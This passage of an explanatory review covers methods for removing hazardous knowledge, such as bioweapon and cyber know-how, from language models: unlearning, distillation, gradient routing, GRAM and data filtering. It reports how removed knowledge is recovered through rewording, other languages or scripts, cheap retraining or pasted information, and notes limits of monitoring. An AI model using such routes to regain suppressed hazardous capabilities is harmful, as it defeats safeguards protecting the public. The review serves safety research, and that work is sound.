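Deleting the direction more than doubled the error on A. Training the output to stay low did not harm A, because it did not change the compressed layer. The usual tests would rate this the better unlearning method, even though B was still in the layer. When the researchers restored one number, the constant added to B's output before the ReLU, the detection score rose from 0.50 to 0.82.

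This outcome is unsurprising given the loss they used, which adds to the ordinary reconstruction error a penalty 16 times as heavy on the size of B's output. For a feature of strength *x*, the output that minimises the total is *x*/17. This smaller output distinguishes inputs with B from inputs without it exactly as well as before, and nothing in the loss rewarded removing information about B.

Samanta and colleagues also show that a larger output doesn't prove that knowledge has been recovered. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, B's output rose, but it rose even more on inputs that contained only A. A test of whether knowledge has survived therefore has to include cases where the correct response is no output.

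So far the compressed layer had been frozen, which guaranteed that B would survive there. When the researchers let that layer train as well, the length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to about 0.002, and restoring the constant no longer helped. To find the cause, they trained the silenced networks on only the other 15 outputs. B's vector still shrank to almost nothing. It didn't shrink at all if B never appeared in the inputs, and it shrank only slightly, to 0.18, if they trained B's output alone.

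The unwanted feature, B, faded because it interfered with the others, although interference is usually considered a drawback of packing features together. If one unit of B shifts another feature's output by *c*, and B is unrelated to that feature, this adds *c*² times B's variance to the squared error. Training reduces this error by reducing *c*. A more flexible probe could still detect B, but its score fell from 0.93 to 0.72, and adding a little noise to the activations reduced it to chance.

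The proof requires B to be independent of the features the network keeps. Nerve agents and pesticides are not independent, so a network could predict one better by keeping some information about the other. Training on pesticides might then preserve the knowledge of nerve agents that the developer wants to remove.

### Questions in other languages

Skow and colleagues tested whether knowledge survives unlearning by asking for it in different ways. They trained models from three families on invented author profiles and other short texts, each model in one of 27 languages. They then applied an unlearning method in the same language and stopped once it had removed about 95% of the model's access to the knowledge in that language, so that no method would look better just because it ran longer. Afterward, they tested the models in 174 combinations of language and script. The table gives the share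 of access that each method removed.

| Method | Same language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18% |

RMU left three quarters of the access intact in the language where it worked worst. GradDiff's figure of 110.5% means it overshot, making the right answers less likely than in a model never trained on them.

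The percentages exaggerate how much was left to find in some languages. Learning a fact in one language raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in that language, but by only 0.09 on average when both the question and answer were in another language, and a third of that smaller gain is 0.03.

Changing the script within one language produced a much larger gap. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Roman letters, the probability of the right answer to one such question fell from 0.54 to below 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Rewording a question also changed the result. In an English example, after unlearning had supposedly removed an author's name from a model, the name's probability was 0.62 when the question began with "What is" and 0.83 when it began with "Tell me".

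Such gaps seem to arise because the methods blocked particular ways of asking for a fact but left the underlying knowledge in place. Duplication is another possible reason, since models trained on a fact in two languages often seem to store it twice. But most of these models had learned the facts in only one language, so they had no separate copy from another language's text.

Unlearning in every language at once closed more of these routes but did more damage to facts the model should have kept and to its writing in several languages. Skow and colleagues therefore propose unlearning in a few languages whose internal representations best match those of the rest. This reduced the remaining access in the other languages by 8 to 27% compared with choosing languages without regard to such matches. Combining the languages that worked best on their own was unreliable, perhaps because their representations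 matched those of the same other languages.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Editing starts from weights that already contain the knowledge. A developer can instead suppress the knowledge first, then distil the resulting model into a randomly initialised network.

An experiment with small language models shows why the starting weights matter. Researchers trained one model on everything and another, the oracle, on everything except the target subject. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle, one starting from the full model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' outputs nearly matched the oracle's, so no test of their answers would have told them apart. But when the researchers taught them the target subject, the student that started from the full model's weights learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Subliminal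 learning similarly depends on shared starting weights.

But the student has to learn everything else again, which takes much of the computation that unlearning was meant to save. Developers who already plan to distil a model can suppress the knowledge first with little extra work. Others can partially damage the old weights, then repair them by distillation. More damage takes more computation to repair and generally makes the knowledge harder to bring back, though damage alone doesn't guarantee removal.

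Distillation compresses a model and also filters what it knows, because the student learns only what shows in the teacher's outputs. Pruning and quantisation also shrink a model, but they don't filter it this way because they keep the old weights. The rounding in quantisation can even undo an edit. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.5 either way.

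Distillation filters out knowledge regardless of whether it is dangerous or useful. If the teacher still gives the correct hacking answers the highest probability, as 14 of Shone and Dunlap's models did, a student that imitates those probabilities may learn the answers too. It may also learn knowledge that appears only in the teacher's Persian outputs, if the training text includes Persian. A rare but harmless skill may disappear because nothing in the training text brought it out. Distillation can make suppression much more durable, but only if the teacher's dangerous knowledge was already well suppressed.

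### Entanglement or a shortcut?

Unlearning may fail because the knowledge to be removed is entangled with knowledge the model has to keep. The computer scientist Peter Triantafillou describes a "tug of war" between the two in the Axios article. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that really deleted hazardous knowledge might do badly on today's tests, because it would also damage the model's knowledge of related subjects. The damage from unlearning in every language fits this explanation. So does an experiment on two small models in which researchers suppressed sparse autoencoder features related to biology. Suppressing single features removed some hazardous answers with few side effects, but suppressing several at once to cover more topics did at least as much harm elsewhere as RMU.

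The other explanation is that training finds the easiest way to reach a low loss. In the network of Samanta and colleagues, silencing B's output was enough. Similarly, a method that only has to change a language model's answers can add a trigger or block the last few layers.

Facts about invented authors help decide between these explanations. An invented author's date of birth has almost no bearing on anything else, so removing it shouldn't require removing shared knowledge. Yet after unlearning, a reworded question or a decoder could still recover such facts. Packing could entangle even unrelated facts, but it wouldn't explain why changing the alphabet brings the answer back. These facts aren't unusually hard to remove, either. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts added by fine-tuning than on facts from the original training. Ai2, a research institute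 that publishes its models' training data, reports that knowledge is harder to erase the more often it appears in that data.

Results from better methods also suggest that training takes a shortcut. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) exclude directions that many kinds of text share from the update, so that it changes only what is specific to the target. They report that the knowledge stays out more reliably and general performance doesn't suffer. Reisizadeh and colleagues train the model against decoders trained to recover the target from its hidden layers. In tests on invented authors, this reduced leakage over repeated answers by 83% while the model remained about as useful. On news stories, compared with an earlier method designed to resist relearning, it reduced relearning of the exact wording by 61%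 but of the knowledge by only 19%. If entanglement were the only obstacle, changing the training objective should not have helped without doing more damage elsewhere.

The models trained on filtered text lack much of the knowledge about biological threats but keep their other abilities, so weights that meet both demands exist, at least for that subject. Reaching such weights from a model that has already learned the material may still take large changes throughout the network, which would explain why training from scratch works better than editing. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap suggest separating hazardous knowledge during training.

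A model may still be able to work out a fact that has been perfectly deleted. The oracle could work it out too, so this counts as success under the definition of unlearning. A model could therefore meet both demands and still give a dangerous answer.

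## Building separation in during training

Developers can leave text that teaches hazardous knowledge out of the training data, or use gradient routing to control which weights learn from it, instead of removing the knowledge after training. Gradient routing is attractive because developers could use one model, keeping the knowledge for vetted users and removing it for everyone else.

### Choosing which weights learn

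The method comes from *Gradient Routing* by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024). A developer who wanted a removable store of virology would take four steps:

1. Label the training texts as virology or not.
2. Reserve part of the network for virology, such as a few extra neurons in each layer.
3. Train the whole network, but multiply each gradient by a mask that depends on the label. For a virology text, the mask is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the rest, so only the reserved weights change.
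4. Delete the reserved part after training.

The mask restricts only learning, so the network still uses all its weights to predict the next word of a virology text. The reserved neurons can therefore use the network's knowledge of general English and chemistry without storing it again.

In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then redraw them. The digits 0 to 4 could train the code only through its first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only through the other 16. A penalty discouraged unnecessary activity. A new decoder that received only the last 16 numbers learned to redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without this routing, a network trained on one group can redraw the other quite well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

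### Absorption

Filtering and routing both need labels, which are expensive and often wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier used for *Deep Ignorance* has a recall of 98% but a precision of 44%. It misses few hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

When a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model learns from it. Routing can limit this through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled virology texts first builds useful features in the reserved neurons. Those features then help predict unlabelled virology texts, so little error remains for the other weights to learn from.

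Suppose, for example, that a network has two weights and outputs *c* + *m*, where *c* belongs to the general part and *m* to the reserved part. Both start at 0, and the topic requires an output of 1. Labelled examples update only *m*, while unlabelled ones update both weights equally. If half the examples have labels, *m* grows twice as fast as *c*, and learning stops at *m* = 2/3 and *c* = 1/3. Deleting the reserved part then leaves a third of the ability. If the developer had filtered out the labelled half instead, *c* would have grown to 1 on the unlabelled half. If all the labelled examples had come first, *m* alone would have reached 1, leaving no error to update *c*.

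Cloud and colleagues found the effect in language models too. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. In another experiment, they tried to remove stories that mentioned forests or trees. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed more than filtering did. According to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a post arguing for the method, labelling half the stories raised error by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering. When every story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining better. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers routed.

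Their largest test shows the same weakness. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had come to depend on them for ordinary text too. A little further training repaired most of the general damage. After they retrained the model on two virology examples, its error was still 0.18 above the original on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on web text. The virology gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed words, so the neurons had learned more about virology than those words.

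### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues designed Selective Gradient Masking to reduce this damage. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer and apply a different rule to each kind of text:

| Label of the text | Reserved part in use? | Which weights learn |
|---|---|---|
| Topic to remove | Yes | Reserved weights only |
| Safe | No | The other weights only |
| Unlabelled | Yes | All weights |

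Switching off the reserved part for safe texts trains the rest of the model to work without it. The method also blocks changes to the weights directly, whereas the original method masked the signal passed back through the neurons. Masking that signal distorts the updates to earlier layers and still allows training on the topic to change some weights outside the reserved part.

To measure how much unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the model, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage stayed at or below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish lacked labels, and was lower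 in larger models. These percentages may understate how much Spanish the model learned, because the first million tokens of a language teach a model more than the last million. The unlabelled stories were also a random sample, whereas a real classifier tends to miss documents that differ from those it catches, and a module may absorb those less well.

For a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. For comparison, a weak filter left out the biology articles, and a strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table gives each model's loss of performance as a share of training compute. A loss of 38% means that ordinary training on all of Wikipedia reaches the same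 error with 38% less compute.

| Subject | Routing | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Routing removed the most biology knowledge but reduced general performance by about 5%. The filtered models improved on general subjects because they were trained on more text about those subjects with the same total computation.

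The weakly filtered model (middle row) also never read the biology articles, yet it lost only 7% on neighbouring subjects, so the missing articles can't explain most of the 38% loss under routing. Absorption probably caused it, because unlabelled articles on medicine and chemistry are similar enough to biology for the reserved neurons to have learned some of their content. Absorption captures unlabelled hazardous text, but also harmless text that resembles it.

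The removal was much harder to reverse than unlearning was. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on biology until it matched the ordinary model. This took 50 steps for the model unlearned with RMU, 325 for the weakly filtered model, and 350 each for the strictly filtered and routed models. Because general damage could have slowed the routed model's relearning, they also compared it with filtered models stopped early in training, at a similar general error. In this comparison, the routed model relearned faster than the weakly filtered one at first and then at about the same rate, so some of its biology knowledge had been removed only superficially.

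The model was also poor at biology even before anyone removed the reserved part, with a loss of 85%, so it would be useless to a vetted laboratory. When the researchers enlarged the reserved part and let biology text train some of the shared weights, the loss before removal fell to 30%, while the loss after removal fell only from 99% to 88%. Some sharing therefore made the full model much more useful while keeping most of the separation.

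### One model with sixteen configurations

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. They add a small group of neurons, or module, to every layer for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*_in)

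where *E*₁ is the core, which is always on, *E*ᵢ is the module for subject *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on whether the module is on. Text on a restricted subject always updates its own module and sometimes the core as well. During some of the general text, a randomly chosen module is on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each contributed about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Four modules that can each be switched on or off give the model 16 configurations. The main comparisons cover five of these, the core alone and the core with each single module. In a separate test, virology performance was the same with all four modules on as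 with the virology module alone, although the model had never trained with all four on.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* compares GRAM with separate models trained on filtered text. With the module for a subject removed, GRAM predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model that had never read about it, and its general performance stayed near that of a model trained on everything. GRAM and the filtered models were about equally resistant to retraining on half a million tokens of the removed subject, while MaxEnt, a method that unlearns after training, lost most of its effect. Training the five filtered models took five times as much computation in total as training GRAM.

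GRAM's advantage over filtering appeared when half the training text had no labels. Each model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error, so 1 means equal performance and lower is better for a removed subject. GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. It did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers attribute the better removal to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

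Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Leaving the text out

Filtering the training data is the standard for these methods, because a model can't store text it has never read. Researchers can filter whole documents or, as Neil Rathi and Alec Radford did in 2026, individual tokens, which lets the model learn from the rest of a document. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work and tests filtering on models of protein sequences rather than ordinary language.

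Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both on data that included viral proteins and on data with them filtered out. They then compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the rank correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Filtering therefore affected predictions for viral proteins much more than for others, and its effect was greater in larger models.

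The filtering was also cheap to undo. Training the filtered models on the missing proteins restored their performance, and even for the largest model this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, far longer than unlearned models do. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such retraining run costs about 50 dollars if the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

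Routing is at best about as durable as filtering. If a routed model's weights are public, anyone with the removed text and a modest budget can teach it the subject again, as they can with a filtered model. The risk is lower for a company that keeps its weights private and controls fine-tuning.

### Training experts apart

A developer can also train each module separately, so that restricted text never reaches the shared weights. Ai2's FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model from 2025, works this way. Each data owner trains an expert on its own data alongside a frozen copy of a public model, then contributes the expert but not the data. The combined model can run with or without any given expert, so an owner can withdraw later. Each expert has a known source, unlike those in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, which share subjects in unplanned ways.

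Roland and colleagues tested two designs related to FlexOlmo, though not FlexOlmo itself, and the results show why the frozen public model matters. An older design called DEMix gives each subject an expert but has no shared core. On children's stories, it scored 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.95 for GRAM, because every expert had to learn basic English from its own small share of the text. The other design trained a core on general text, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each subject. It did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, but its performance fell when several adapters were on at once, and it was no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. An adapter trained alone cannot adjust to the others or absorb unlabelled text from the main training run.

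These designs also prevent the shared part from learning anything from restricted text. That is the purpose when the text's owner may want to withdraw all of it, but a chemistry model could miss useful knowledge, because a paper on nerve agents also contains ordinary chemistry.

### Who decides where shared chemistry belongs?

In gradient routing, data labels determine which part of the network learns a fact, and usually nobody labels facts individually. If a classifier labels a whole paper as chemical weapons research, the reaction rates in it go to the weapons module along with the recipes. The core may also learn those rates from textbooks, in which case the model stores them twice. If the rates appear nowhere else in the training data, deleting the module deletes them too.

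GRAM makes the decision adjustable by setting the share of restricted text that also updates the core. Anthropic's summary describes the core as frozen during restricted text, but in the main experiment the core learned from about half of that text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* shows the effect of changing this share, using children's stories. Four story topics, such as alien encounters, stand in for restricted subjects, and the scores work as before.

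| Restricted text that also updates the core | Other stories | Topic with module on | Topic with module removed | Removed topic after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Keeping all restricted text out of the core gave the cleanest removal, but the model did worse on everything else and even on the restricted topics, because the core and the modules each lost something they could have shared. Full sharing gave the best performance, but retraining brought the removed topics back almost completely. This trade-off, measured here within one method, is expected from the argument from compression. It is gradual, and at 30% sharing the model came close to the filtered ones on all four measures.

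Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics absent from their training data, because most of the information required to predict a story about aliens is common to all stories. No separation method removes that shared information, and none should, because predicting other stories requires it.

The core can also come to depend on the modules. When a random module was on for every general text in training, the core's score without any module fell to 0.79. When no module was ever on for general text, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on. When a module was on for only some general texts, the core scored about 0.93 either way. The core therefore has to learn to work both with and without a module, which takes up some of its training.

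Some hazardous knowledge may not separate cleanly from useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon is part of general biology, so removing only texts about weapons may leave enough knowledge to build one. They expect routing to allow better trade-offs than filtering, but concede that removing an ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

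### Can a capable model work it out again?

Removing a module doesn't encapsulate the missing knowledge, because nothing stops the model from acquiring it again and reasoning with it. Even if the separation is perfect, a sufficiently capable model that keeps all of general chemistry might rediscover nerve agents, since people discovered them by reasoning and experiment from such knowledge. A model with web access could look the information up, and a user could paste it into the conversation. Shilov and colleagues expect routed models to be vulnerable to pasted information, as other researchers have found filtered models to be.

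Results from biology are mixed on how much a model can recover from what remains after filtering. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some families of viruses, a 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, and what it had learned about other viruses did little to compensate. But when they trained a filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict mutation effects using only non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that simple linear probes can find dual-use signals in the representations of filtered models. Permitted data can therefore restore part of a removed ability, at least for closely related tasks.

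Protein models don't reason step by step, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier chatbot could derive. A direct test would give a routed model and an ordinary one the same problems from the removed subject, with increasing amounts of time to reason. If the routed model catches up, removal only delays the model. If it levels off below the ordinary model, the missing knowledge probably depended on experiments or details that reasoning can't supply. Even a delay could be useful, because long reasoning costs money and gives monitors more text to inspect.

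*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* suggests monitoring when a model uses the restricted module as another safeguard. Monitoring could reveal a trusted user asking for something unexpected, but it wouldn't detect a model that worked out the same answer using only its core.

### From 5 billion parameters to the frontier

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that it performed similarly to a filtered model at each size. As the models grew, those without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on virology mostly by learning general English, while a large one has more left to learn from virology itself. Rathi and Radford's language models and Maiwald and colleagues' protein models also lost more from filtering as they grew, so the trend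 is probably not specific to GRAM.

The evidence from the largest models is less certain. The researchers did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, they also changed how GRAM combined gradients from different batches, which made the virology module stronger than they intended. They think better settings would correct this. They measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot would preserve the separation.

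Larger models also seemed to resist retraining better, but the test was easier for them to pass. The attacker always had about half a million tokens on each removed subject, which was roughly a fifth of what the smallest ordinary model had been trained on for that subject and 0.2% of what the largest had. A fairer test would give the attacker more data for larger models.

The comparisons are also relative. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, larger models still outperformed smaller ones on the subjects they had supposedly lost. A frontier model without its virology module might do far worse on virology than the full version, yet still do better than a small model trained on all the virology data. Developers would need to measure whether the model without the module can help someone build a weapon, which they can't determine from the gap between the two versions.
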